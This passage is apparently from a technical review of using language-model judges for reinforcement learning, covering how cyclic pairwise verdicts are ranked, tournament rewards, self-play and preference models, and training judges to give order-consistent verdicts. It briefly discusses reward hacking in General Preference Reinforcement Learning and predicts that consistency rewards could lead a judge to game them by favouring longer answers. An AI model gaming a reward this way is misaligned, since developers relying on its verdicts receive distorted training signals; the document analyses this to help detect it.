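The protocol could therefore account for much of the reported drop, though the calculation can't show how much of the drop it caused with the real judges. A fairer test would have the judge compare the two rollouts directly in both conditions. Another option is to replace the hinted answers with ordinary rollouts and apply the same scoring rule to both.

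## How can cyclic verdicts be turned into a ranking, and should they be?

A developer can turn any set of verdicts into a ranking, but when the verdicts contain a cycle, different rules can produce different rankings from the same verdicts. If the cycle comes from errors, it makes sense to repair it. If it reflects a stable preference, every ranking contradicts part of that preference, and some training methods use the pairwise comparisons instead of a ranking. The limited evidence suggests that errors are the more common cause.

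### One cyclic group, four rules

Suppose a judge compares four rollouts, W, X, Y and Z, ten times per pair, five times in each order. W beats X by 7 votes to 3, X beats Y by 9 to 1, and Y beats W by 6 to 4. Each of the three beats Z by 8 to 2.

Win counting takes the majority verdict for each pair and ranks by number of wins. W, X and Y tie with two wins each, and Z has none.

Bradley–Terry fitting gives each rollout a score $s_i$ and assumes that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$. The scores that make the observed votes most probable here are 1.63 for X, 1.51 for W, 1.07 for Y and 0 for Z. X comes first because it has the most votes, 20 out of 30, even though W beat it directly. When every pair has the same number of votes, this method ranks rollouts by their total votes.

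The Kemeny rule picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Here that order is W, X, Y, Z, which contradicts 16 votes: three for X over W, one for Y over X, six for Y over W, and six for Z over the other three. The Bradley–Terry order contradicts 20. The Kemeny order breaks the cycle by overriding its narrowest win, Y's 6 to 4 over W. With eight rollouts, a program can check all 40,320 possible orders.

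A tiered ranking leaves the cycle unresolved and treats the rollouts in it as tied. Two rollouts share a tier if a chain of wins leads from each to the other, so W, X and Y share the top tier and Z is alone below them. *BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) uses this rule to rank documents for search.

The table shows the advantages GRPO would compute. Rollouts in the Kemeny order receive equally spaced rewards from 1 to 0, and rollouts in the same tier each receive the average reward for their places.

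| Rule | Ranking | Advantages for W, X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| Win counting | W, X and Y tie, then Z | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Bradley–Terry | X, W, Y, Z | +0.72, +0.89, +0.03, −1.64 |
| Kemeny | W, X, Y, Z | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Tied tiers | W, X and Y tie, then Z | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

All four rules treat Z the same way, but they differ on whether training should favour W, X or neither, and on whether it should make Y more or less likely.

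The choice between Bradley–Terry and Kemeny depends on how the judge makes mistakes. If every vote is equally likely to be wrong, however far apart the two rollouts are, then Kemeny's order, which contradicts the fewest votes, is also the most probable one. Bradley–Terry assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so it treats X's 9 to 1 win as evidence of a large gap. The measurements of verdict flips fit that assumption better, although a vote can also be lopsided because a small difference is easy to see.

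Collecting more votes may help more than choosing a better rule. A fair coin tossed ten times gives a split of 6 to 4 or wider about three times in four, so Y's win over W could easily be chance. If further votes reversed it, the cycle would disappear and every rule except Bradley–Terry would necessarily return W, X, Y, Z. With only one vote per pair, the Kemeny rule produces a three-way tie, because three orders each contradict one of the verdicts in the cycle.

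### What one wrong verdict does

Win counting and tied tiers agree in this small group but can differ greatly in a larger one. The judge from the section on cycles ranks eight rollouts perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best. The wins are 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so win counting keeps most of the ranking. The Kemeny rule recovers the full ranking, which contradicts only the wrong verdict. Tied tiers lose the whole ranking, because the wrong verdict completes a loop through all eight rollouts and puts them in a single tier, which makes every advantage zero.

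Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a single error can merge a long chain in this way, but in their data this seems to have happened rarely with capable judges. They had language models order 10 or 20 documents at a time and combined the results. When GPT-4.1 ordered 10 at a time, 100 documents ended up in an average of 93.7 tiers, so most had a tier to themselves. When it ordered 20 at a time, the average was 85.3 tiers.

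Documents in the same tier also resembled one another. Their scores on a standard measure of word overlap with the query had a standard deviation of 0.61, compared with 1.03 for equally large sets of neighbouring documents. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that cycles reflect real similarity between documents rather than noise. Both could be true, since a judge makes more random errors on similar documents. The result supports treating cyclic items as close in quality, but it doesn't show that the judge would produce the same cycle again.

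There is little evidence on whether the choice of rule matters in training. Gupta and Kumar compared ranking methods and found that changing the rule moved at most one pair of systems. In RRC, Wang and colleagues enabled the Kemeny step and majority voting together, so their main results don't show what the Kemeny step adds by itself.

### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament needs only one comparison for each rollout it eliminates, or seven for a group of eight. However, the draw affects the result.

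In a knockout between W, X, Y and Z where the majority verdicts decide each match, the bracket alone determines the winner for this cycle, because whichever rollout meets Z in the semi-final wins the tournament. If W meets Z, X beats Y in the other semi-final and then loses to W in the final. If X meets Z, Y beats W and then loses to X. If Y meets Z, W beats X and then loses to Y.

Even without cycles, a knockout tournament gives little information about the rollouts that lose. If the judge ranks eight rollouts perfectly and the draw is random, the second best reaches the final with probability 4/7. Otherwise it meets the best one earlier and is eliminated in the same round as weaker rollouts.

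*ArenaRL*, the tournament method for training agents mentioned in the first section, tries to reduce this luck with seeding. Zhang and colleagues compared five designs:

- In a round robin, every rollout meets every other, and its score is its win rate.
- In anchor-based ranking, one member of the group is an answer the model writes by always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Each of the others meets only this anchor.
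- Seeded single elimination starts with the anchor-based ranking and uses it to set the draw, with the top seed meeting the bottom seed. The round in which a rollout goes out determines its rank, and average scores from earlier matches break ties.
- Double elimination starts from a random draw and removes a rollout after two losses.
- In a Swiss tournament, rollouts with the same record meet in each round. Wins determine the ranking, and ties go to the rollout whose opponents won more often.

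In each match, the judge reads both rollouts, including their reasoning and tool calls, and gives each a score. It then scores them again in the opposite order, so every comparison takes two calls. The rollout with the higher total wins.

Zhang and colleagues trained a travel-planning agent with each design, using groups of eight. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the trained agent's plans to those of a stronger closed model, leaving out ties. Before reinforcement learning, the figure was 16.4%.

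| Design | Comparisons for 8 rollouts | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

According to the paper, the seeded design estimates advantages almost as accurately as a round robin at half the cost. But these figures measure how well the trained agents perform, not how closely each design's rankings match those of a round robin. With 250 test queries, chance could move each figure by about three points, enough to make the top three designs hard to tell apart.

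The case for seeded elimination is stronger when its need for fewer comparisons is used to allow larger groups. With 16 rollouts, it takes 30 comparisons, close to the 28 of a round robin with eight, and it raised the win rate to 41.8%. However, the model has to generate twice as many rollouts, which takes a lot of resources for agents that call tools.

When the same judge scored answers one at a time, ordinary GRPO stayed at 16.4%, no better than the starting model. But the judge read only the final answers in that setup, whereas in the tournament it also read the reasoning and tool calls. Qwen3-Max, one of the two judges in the evaluation, had also supplied the rewards in training. The judges agreed with human evaluators 73.9% of the time in the paper's check.

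Seeding makes the draw less random but doesn't resolve a cycle. In the group of four, Z would probably be the bottom seed and be drawn against the top seed. The rollout drawn against Z wins the tournament, so the winner would be whichever of W, X and Y did best against the anchor.

*ArenaRL* also turns the final ranks into equally spaced rewards. In a group of eight, the advantages always run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps, whether the matches were clear wins, near ties or part of a cycle. Unlike a win rate, this reward cannot reflect that the judge found the rollouts nearly equal.

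### Repeating the tournament

Holding several tournaments with different draws also reduces the effect of any single draw. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles eight rollouts and divides them into heats of two or four. The judge picks one winner from a heat of two, or two winners from a heat of four. Winners get a point and advance. After $M$ tournaments, the method adds up each rollout's points and rescales the totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.

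A single tournament gives the cyclic group misleading scores. If W is paired with Z in the first round, W gets two points, X gets one, and Y and Z get none, even though the judge prefers Y to Z. Averaged over all three possible first-round pairings, W, X and Y get one point each and Z gets none. Repeating the tournament with different pairings therefore moves the scores towards the tie that win counting gives.

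Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, to write research reports and scored it on Deep Research Bench. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in both training and evaluation. A tournament takes seven calls to the judge with heats of two, and three calls with heats of four.

| Reward | Judge calls for 8 rollouts | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pointwise method at that step | at least 8 | 42.8 | 50.7 |
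| Every pair, win rate | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Heats of two, 1 tournament | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Heats of two, 2 tournaments | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Heats of two, 3 tournaments | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Heats of two, 4 tournaments | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Heats of two, 8 tournaments | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| Heats of four, 1 tournament | 3 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| Heats of four, 2 tournaments | 6 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Heats of four, 3 tournaments | 9 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
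| Heats of four, 4 tournaments | 12 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| Heats of four, 8 tournaments | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

The paper reports a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but that figure is the best tournament's lead over comparing every pair. The best pointwise method scored slightly higher than comparing every pair, and the tournament's lead over it is 4.38 points. Both figures compare the best of ten tournament settings with a single run of each baseline. The ten settings average 51.8 after 1,100 steps, only 1.2 points above comparing every pair.

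More tournaments should give a less noisy ranking, but the scores don't rise steadily with $M$. Among the settings with heats of two, three tournaments gave the best score after 600 training steps and the worst after 1,100. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, but each setting had only one training run, so differences between runs could also explain the pattern. With 28 calls each, running four tournaments and comparing all pairs scored the same after 600 steps, and the tournaments scored 4.5 points higher after 1,100.

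Scores from another judge, Qwen3-30B, give firmer support. At step 600, the models trained with one to four tournaments and heats of four all beat the all-pairs model, scoring 38.6 to 43.1 compared with 35.5. On HealthBench-Professional, a test of medical answers, models trained with one to four tournaments and heats of two scored 51.1 to 52.5 and the all-pairs model scored 51.7, so the choice hardly mattered there.

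Training time also didn't fall in proportion to the number of judge calls. Training took 60 hours with a single tournament, which used seven calls per prompt, and 11 hours with pointwise scoring, which used eight. Comparing every pair took 89 hours, and four tournaments took 73. The tournament may be slower than pointwise scoring because the judge has to read two long reports per call and each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

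Neither *ArenaRL* nor *Tournament-GRPO* tests its designs separately on groups with cycles. Their results show that a model can learn from a partial set of comparisons, but they do not show how best to rank a cyclic group.

### Cycles without mistakes

All of these methods try to resolve cycles or average them away, but a consistent rule can also produce a cycle. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May described people choosing among three possible marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. A person who always prefers the partner who is better on two of the three qualities can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

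The same can happen with a judge that uses a list of criteria. Suppose it rates three answers from 1 to 3 on each criterion and prefers the answer that wins on more of them:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a judge prefers whichever response wins on more criteria. If A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity, the verdicts form a cycle even when the judge applies the rule perfectly. Swapping the order in which the responses are presented or repeating the comparisons will not remove it.

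It is debatable whether to accept such a cycle, because the rule ignores how much better an answer is on each criterion. If the ratings are comparable, the developer can add them up, and all three answers tie at 6. If accuracy has the largest weight, a weighted sum always puts A ahead of C, and either A or B comes first, depending on the weights. The cycle is hard to avoid only if there is no agreed way to trade one quality against another.

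Cycles can also arise from combining the preferences of several people who each have a consistent ranking. In the Condorcet paradox, a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A panel of three language models could produce the same cycle by majority vote, and so could a single judge that has learned to predict what most people prefer.

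Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair of answers is exactly tied, a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. To represent them, the model only has to give the higher reward to the answer most people prefer in each pair.

Scores can match every verdict only if the verdicts contain no cycles, because A can't score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. If there are no cycles, some answer beats all the rest. The developer can give it the highest reward, set it aside and repeat with the remaining answers. Having no cycles is a weaker condition than the cycle-sum condition in the section on rewards, which requires the scores to match the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

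Liu and colleagues also show that checking triples is enough to find out whether there is a cycle. Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle until only three answers remain.

They also argue that cycles are almost certain when there are many possible answers. If at least three people rank $n$ answers independently and at random, the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2 n}$ for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches one exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The result also holds when some answers are more popular than others, as long as the ratio between the most and least popular stays bounded.

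The theorem covers any cycle among the answers, even one among three poor answers, which wouldn't stop a reward model from identifying the best answer overall. It also assumes random, independent rankings, which leaves out much of the agreement that real people show, for example that a correct answer beats gibberish. The theorem shows that some cycle is likely to exist, but not that cycles are common among the few rollouts in a training group.

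### Training on the preferences themselves

If a cycle is real, a developer can avoid scores and treat training as a game between two models. In Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, each model tries to write answers that the judge prefers to the other's. The aim is a model $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

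Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can gain by changing its answers. In practice, the method also penalises both models for moving too far from a reference model.

Without that penalty, and taking the vote shares as probabilities, the solution for the group of four is to write W 57% of the time, Y 29%, X 14% and Z never. In a three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to how far the preference between the other two is from 50%. W gets the largest share because the vote between X and Y was the most lopsided. X, which Bradley–Terry ranks first, gets the smallest share of the three. Against this mixture, W, X and Y each win half the time and Z wins 20%, so no opponent wins more than half the time.

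According to Liu and colleagues, when there are no exact ties, the equilibrium is a single answer if and only if one answer beats all the others. Otherwise, the equilibrium is a mix of at least three answers. One answer can beat all the others even when some of those others form a cycle. In their example, three answers beat one another in a circle, but a fourth beats each of them with a probability of 51% to 53%, so the equilibrium is always to write the fourth.

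Liu and colleagues see the mixture as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences that a fully optimised reward model would suppress. This is a good argument when the prompt asks for an opinion and the cycle comes from people's differing preferences. It is much weaker when the cycle comes from a judge's mistakes, because the model would then learn to vary its answers in response to noise.

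Training two models takes a lot of compute, but Self-Play Preference Optimization (Swamy and colleagues, 2024) needs only one, which acts as its own opponent. This works because both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. The model samples several answers, a judge compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts this method among the game-based approaches.

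*Pref-GRPO* uses this same win-rate reward, so a developer who counts wins within a group is already playing a version of this game, perhaps without intending to. In theory, the average of all the models over the course of self-play training approaches the equilibrium if the updates are suitable, but the latest model can keep circling, as in the oscillations described in the section on rewards.

### Models that can represent a cycle

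Asking a judge about every pair is slow, so some researchers train a smaller model to predict its preferences. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't represent a cycle. A general preference model can, because it gives each answer several numbers.

In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle at some angle $\theta$, and the log-odds that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ are

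$$s(i,j) = \lambda \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of preferences for that prompt. If A, B and C are at 240°, 120° and 0°, each answer is 120° ahead of the one it beats. With $\lambda = 1$, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70.

Larger versions use several circles and add up the results. The model reads each answer separately, so a group of eight takes eight readings instead of one for each of the 28 pairs. Swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of $s$, so position bias can't enter at prediction time. The model can still learn a bias during training if the judge's verdicts contain one.

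A single circle can't represent the group of four above, because each answer beats only those within the half-circle behind it. Three answers in a cycle are spread too widely to fit in one half-circle, so no answer can beat all three. By the same reasoning, no answer can lose to all three, as Z does. Huang and colleagues prove that adding circles makes it possible to represent a cycle together with an answer that beats all its members, but that for any fixed number of circles, this remains impossible for some cycles.

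Their solution is to add an ordinary score:

$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + \text{cyclic part}$$

The difference in scores $r$ represents the ranking, and the circles represent the rest of the preference. This resembles the earlier split of verdicts into least-squares scores and a cyclic remainder, except that a neural network learns both parts. Huang and colleagues report a 1.23% improvement on RewardBench 2 with a 2-billion-parameter model. Such a small gain suggests that a single score already fits most preferences on the benchmark reasonably well.

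*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a general preference model with three circles as the reward for a method like GRPO. For each circle, the method averages a rollout's results against the rest of the group and divides by the standard deviation on that circle. It then adds the three values, giving more weight to circles with a larger $\lambda$. If differences between rollouts become concentrated on one circle, which may be a sign of reward hacking, the method reduces that circle's weight and keeps the model closer to its starting point.

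They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and measured its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

| Training method | Ordinary reward model | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.9% | not in this comparison |
| SPPO, an iterative self-play method | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO, a similar method built for general preference models | 40.4% | 39.0% |
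| General Preference Reinforcement Learning | not applicable | 56.5% |

The new method beat GRPO by 14.6 points with the length correction and 7.8 points without it, and its answers were the shortest in the comparison. The two older methods did slightly worse with a general preference model than with an ordinary one, and wrote longer answers, so being able to represent cycles was not enough to improve training. The new method also differs from GRPO in that it scales each circle separately and protects against reward hacking.

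Umer and colleagues' method computes advantages by averaging each answer's scores over the group, which is another reason to doubt that cycles explain the gain. In the example with three answers spaced 120° apart, each answer wins once and loses once by the same amount, so its average is zero. The general preference model can represent this cycle, but the method learns nothing from it, just as it would if it used win rates.

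### Does the cycle survive a second look?

Whether to repair a cycle or keep it depends on its source. A developer can test this by checking whether the same cycle returns when the judge sees each pair in both orders, when the judge repeats the comparisons, and when another judge replaces it.

Each step rules out a different cause. A cycle caused by position bias should disappear when the answers swap places, and one that arose by chance should usually disappear when the comparisons are repeated. A cycle that remains after both checks probably reflects the judge's own criteria, as in May's example. A second judge then shows whether those criteria are peculiar to one model. Even if the judges agree, people may not share the preference, because different language models can have the same faults.

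If the judge is a panel that votes, the developer should also look at each member's verdicts. If every member ranks the answers consistently and only the majority vote is cyclic, as in the Condorcet paradox, better judging won't remove the cycle. The developer then has to decide whose preferences should count, or accept a mixture of answers.

Testing whether a cycle is more than noise requires new calls, because a judge that picks at random produces an average of 14 cycles among eight responses. If that judge compares all three pairs in a cycle again in both orders, it has a 1 in 64 chance of reproducing the full cycle, so on average only about 0.2 of the 14 would survive. The check takes six calls per cycle, or twelve if each order is repeated once.

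None of the studies described so far has run the whole test on the same triples. Xu and colleagues came closest, and found only one non-transitive triple among 217 instructions with order-stable verdicts, which suggests that stable cycles were rare for GPT-4-Turbo. Gupta and Kumar used repeats and four judges, but apparently no swaps, and we can't tell from their rates whether the judges produced the same cycles.

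This literature has no published answer for rollouts of a single model, so a developer would have to run the test on a sample of training groups. Until then, it is safer to give the members of a three-way cycle equal rewards, since a full ranking would favour one of them based on verdicts that might change with another six calls to the judge.

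## Can a judge be trained to give the same verdict in both orders?

Training reduces verdict flips but doesn't eliminate them. The trained pairwise judges below still change their verdict on about 8% to more than 40% of pairs, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Some of the pairs that stop flipping end up wrong in both orders.

Xu and colleagues shuffled the answers during training for Rubric-ARM, which shows the judge both orders but doesn't check whether its two verdicts on the same pair agree. Two other methods include that check, and although they don't guarantee consistency the way PINE's change to attention does, the judges they train run on ordinary software.

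### Paying the judge only if it is right twice

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with GRPO on 22,000 pairs of answers for which they already knew the better answer. For about 17,000 pairs, which came from user requests, a language model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. The rest were math problems, where the worse answer had the wrong final result. The judge reasoned before naming a winner, and a program checked the verdict.

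Each training batch contains both orders of a pair, so training can use either of two rewards. The simpler one gives the judge 1 for every correct verdict, while the consistency reward gives 1 only if the judge is correct in both orders.

A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one of the two orders, so the simpler reward gives it an average of 0.5 per verdict, the same as a judge that picks at random. Under the consistency reward, the judge that always picks the first answer gets 0, while the random judge still averages 0.25.

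The table shows results on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answer pairs with checkable results. The first two rows after the untrained judge use the simpler reward.

| Pairwise judge | PPE, accuracy in each order | JudgeBench, accuracy in each order | PPE, right in both | JudgeBench, right in both | PPE, flips | JudgeBench, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 54.7% / 54.1% | 67.4% / 42.3% | 30.2% | 32.3% | 44.1% | 37.4% |
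| 8B, one random order per pair | 58.3% / 57.6% | 48.3% / 59.4% | 38.3% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| 8B, both orders | 59.2% / 58.4% | 63.1% / 51.4% | 39.1% | 42.0% | 36.8% | 27.7% |
| 8B, both orders, consistency reward | 58.4% / 58.2% | 52.3% / 64.6% | 43.9% | 45.4% | 28.7% | 26.0% |
| 70B, both orders | 72.9% / 72.3% | 68.9% / 72.6% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 21.9% | 20.6% |

On PPE Correctness, accuracy hardly differs between the two orders for any judge, yet the small judges change their verdict on 29% to 44% of pairs when the order is swapped. Training on both orders instead of one random order didn't change that rate, although it helped on JudgeBench. The consistency reward had a large effect on PPE Correctness but a small one on JudgeBench, where the judge's accuracy still differed by 12 points between the orders, though it was now more accurate in the other order.

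The larger judge changed its verdict least often when the order was swapped, even without the consistency reward. It still did so on about a fifth of pairs, despite a prompt instruction not to let the order influence its decision.

Greater consistency did not always improve accuracy. On PPE Correctness, the consistency reward cut flips by 8.1 points. The share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by only 4.8 points, so the share with no correct verdict in either order must have risen by 3.3 points. Accuracy averaged over the two orders fell from 58.8% to 58.3%. On JudgeBench, it rose from 57.3% to 58.5%.

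### Computing the advantage across both orders

GRPO compares each verdict only with others on the same prompt, and swapping the two answers makes a new prompt. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, and training samples four verdicts in each order. All four are right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. The rewards within each order are identical, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, even though its verdicts depend entirely on position.

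Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, call this problem permutation-blindness. Their method, PA-GRPO, pools the verdicts from both orders before computing advantages:

$$A^{(t,i)} = \frac{r^{(t,i)} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r^{(t,i)}$ is the reward for verdict $i$ in order $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all verdicts in both orders. With rewards of +1 for correct and −1 for wrong, the four correct verdicts in the example get advantages of +1 and the four wrong ones −1. Training then makes picking the first answer more likely in one order and less likely in the other. The judge can fit both updates by preferring an answer for its content, but not by generally favoring the first position.

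Pooling matters less if each order already produces a mix of right and wrong verdicts, because ordinary GRPO then reinforces the right ones in both orders.

PA-GRPO also adds a consistency reward. It pairs each verdict in one order with a verdict in the other and gives both +1 if they favour the same answer and −1 if they don't. A weight $\lambda$, normally 1, sets how much the consistency reward counts relative to correctness.

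Zheng and colleagues trained three judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table compares ordinary GRPO with PA-GRPO on four judging benchmarks, including PreferenceBench, another set of answer pairs. Consistency is the share of pairs for which a judge picks the same winner in both orders.

| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 75.7 → 77.6% | 80.6 → 88.0% | 65.4 → 71.7% |
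| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 48.2 → 57.1% | 56.1 → 58.3% | 28.2 → 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PreferenceBench | 82.2 → 86.2% | 85.1 → 87.2% | 76.3 → 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 70.9 → 71.0% | 76.9 → 82.7% | 61.5 → 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 78.1 → 78.8% | 82.5 → 86.4% | 69.3 → 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 50.4 → 60.1% | 62.6 → 70.0% | 34.8 → 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, PreferenceBench | 82.9 → 88.9% | 77.3 → 89.6% | 76.2 → 83.7% |
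| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench | 86.8 → 84.4% | 86.7 → 88.9% | 80.2 → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 81.0 → 81.4% | 90.6 → 91.6% | 73.7 → 74.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 61.4 → 59.4% | 74.2 → 75.2% | 45.1 → 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, PreferenceBench | 89.1 → 90.2% | 90.3 → 92.1% | 83.3 → 86.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, RewardBench | 88.2 → 90.5% | 91.4 → 92.1% | 83.9 → 86.6% |

Consistency rose in all twelve cases and accuracy in ten, but reasoning and ordinary GRPO account for most of the improvement over the untrained judge. On MT-Bench, Llama's consistency was 25.2% when it answered directly, 68.2% when it reasoned first, 80.6% after ordinary GRPO and 88.0% after PA-GRPO.

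The gains also depend on how the answers are labelled. In training, the first answer was always labelled A and the second B, so swapping two answers also swapped their labels. When the researchers swapped the answers but kept each one's original label, the Llama judge's consistency on PreferenceBench fell from 87.2% to 66.9%, and its accuracy from 86.2% to 74.2%. Developers should therefore test a trained judge with the exact prompt format it will use to supply rewards.

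### When agreement pays more than being right

The two methods' consistency rewards treat wrong verdicts differently. The table shows the average reward per verdict for a pair judged once in each order, excluding PA-GRPO's small length and format terms.

| Reward | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (+1 or −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Consistency reward in *J1* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
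| PA-GRPO with $\lambda = 1$ | 2 | −1 | 0 |

PA-GRPO gives a judge the highest reward for being right in both orders, but it gives a higher reward for being wrong in both than for being right in only one. The average reward is $\lambda - 1$ for two wrong verdicts and $-\lambda$ for one right and one wrong, so this happens whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

PA-GRPO raised Llama's consistency on RewardBench by 5.8 points, but most of that gain came from pairs it got wrong in both orders. Their share grew from 15.4% to 20.4%, while the share it got right in both orders rose by only 0.8 points. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-32B became slightly more consistent and less accurate, but the difference is small and the figures don't quite fit together. With 75.2% consistency and 43.4% of pairs right in both orders, accuracy could be at most 55.8%, not the reported 59.4%.

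Separate tests with Llama support the same conclusion. Adding only the consistency reward to ordinary GRPO raised consistency on all four judging benchmarks but slightly lowered accuracy on three. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 increased consistency on MT-Bench from 86.4% to 88.6% but reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 76.5%. Pooling the advantages without the consistency reward improved accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Combining the two changes gave the best results on most measures, so the consistency reward is useful, but a developer should check accuracy when setting its weight.

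Rewarding consistency may also teach a judge to favor longer answers, which swap tests can't detect because the longer answer wins in both orders. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two answers is better, and the longer one is better half the time. Under PA-GRPO, always picking the longer answer earns an average reward of 1, while always picking the first earns −1. With the consistency reward in *J1*, the averages are 0.5 and 0. If the reward depends only on correctness, the two habits earn the same.

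Rewarding consistency can therefore teach a judge to replace a position bias with a length bias. That could make the rewards worse, because judging in both orders cancels position bias but not length bias. This is a prediction from the reward formulas, not a measured effect. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully explored how their method interacts with length bias.

### Removing contradictions from the training data

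Many judges learn by imitating a stronger model's verdicts, and they may copy its contradictions. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these contradictions before training. They had Qwen2.5-Max judge every pair of answers that 14 models gave to AlpacaEval questions, in both orders.

For each question, they drew a tournament graph, with a point for every answer and an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair. If the two orders gave different winners, they drew arrows in both directions. They then looked for groups in which you can get from any answer to any other by following the arrows. These are the same groups that formed the tied tiers in the previous section.

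Within each group, the method ranks the answers by number of incoming arrows and keeps only the verdicts that agree with this ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three have the same number of incoming arrows, the method treats them as tied and drops all the verdicts between them. If A and B each won in one order but A has more incoming arrows, it keeps the verdict for A and drops the one for B. About 80% of the data remained after this filtering.

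Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full data and on the filtered data, then tested it on answers from seven other models. Averaged over five training sets, filtering reduced the share of answers in non-transitive groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random 20% of the data instead had little effect, so the improvement didn't come from training on less data.

These percentages look much higher than the cycle rates reported earlier because they count answers, not triples, and treat every flip as a tie. If A beats B in both orders, but the verdicts for A against C and B against C both flip with the order, all three answers count as non-transitive. The filtering also removes at least one verdict from every pair with conflicting verdicts, so the judge may have improved by learning to flip less often, by producing fewer true cycles, or both.

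Agreement with human preferences rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%, or roughly four more questions on a test of about 650. Qwen2.5-Max, which supplied the training verdicts, agreed with humans 68.9% of the time, even though 68.0% of the answers it judged fell into non-transitive groups. The filtered judge was therefore more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max but agreed with humans slightly less often.

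### Learning separate scores from pairs

A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it avoids order effects. If each answer gets one fixed score, the scores form a ranking, with possible ties but no cycles. If the judge samples a new score for every comparison, random variation can still produce flips and cycles.

Developers can train such a judge on preference pairs, which are cheaper to collect than scores. Whitehouse and colleagues also used their 22,000 pairs to train a pointwise judge. It scores the two answers separately from 0 to 10 and is rewarded for both scores if it scores the better answer higher.

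*IRPM* trains a judge by having it score each answer in a pair four times and rewarding each score separately. A score for the better answer earns +1 if it is above the worse answer's average, and −1 otherwise. A score for the worse answer earns +1 if it is below the better answer's average, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the better answer gets 8, 7, 7 and 6, and the worse gets 7, 6, 6 and 5. The averages are 7 and 6, so the better answer's 6 and the worse answer's 7 earn −1, and the other six scores earn +1. When people strongly preferred one answer, the method also requires a margin between a score and the other answer's average.

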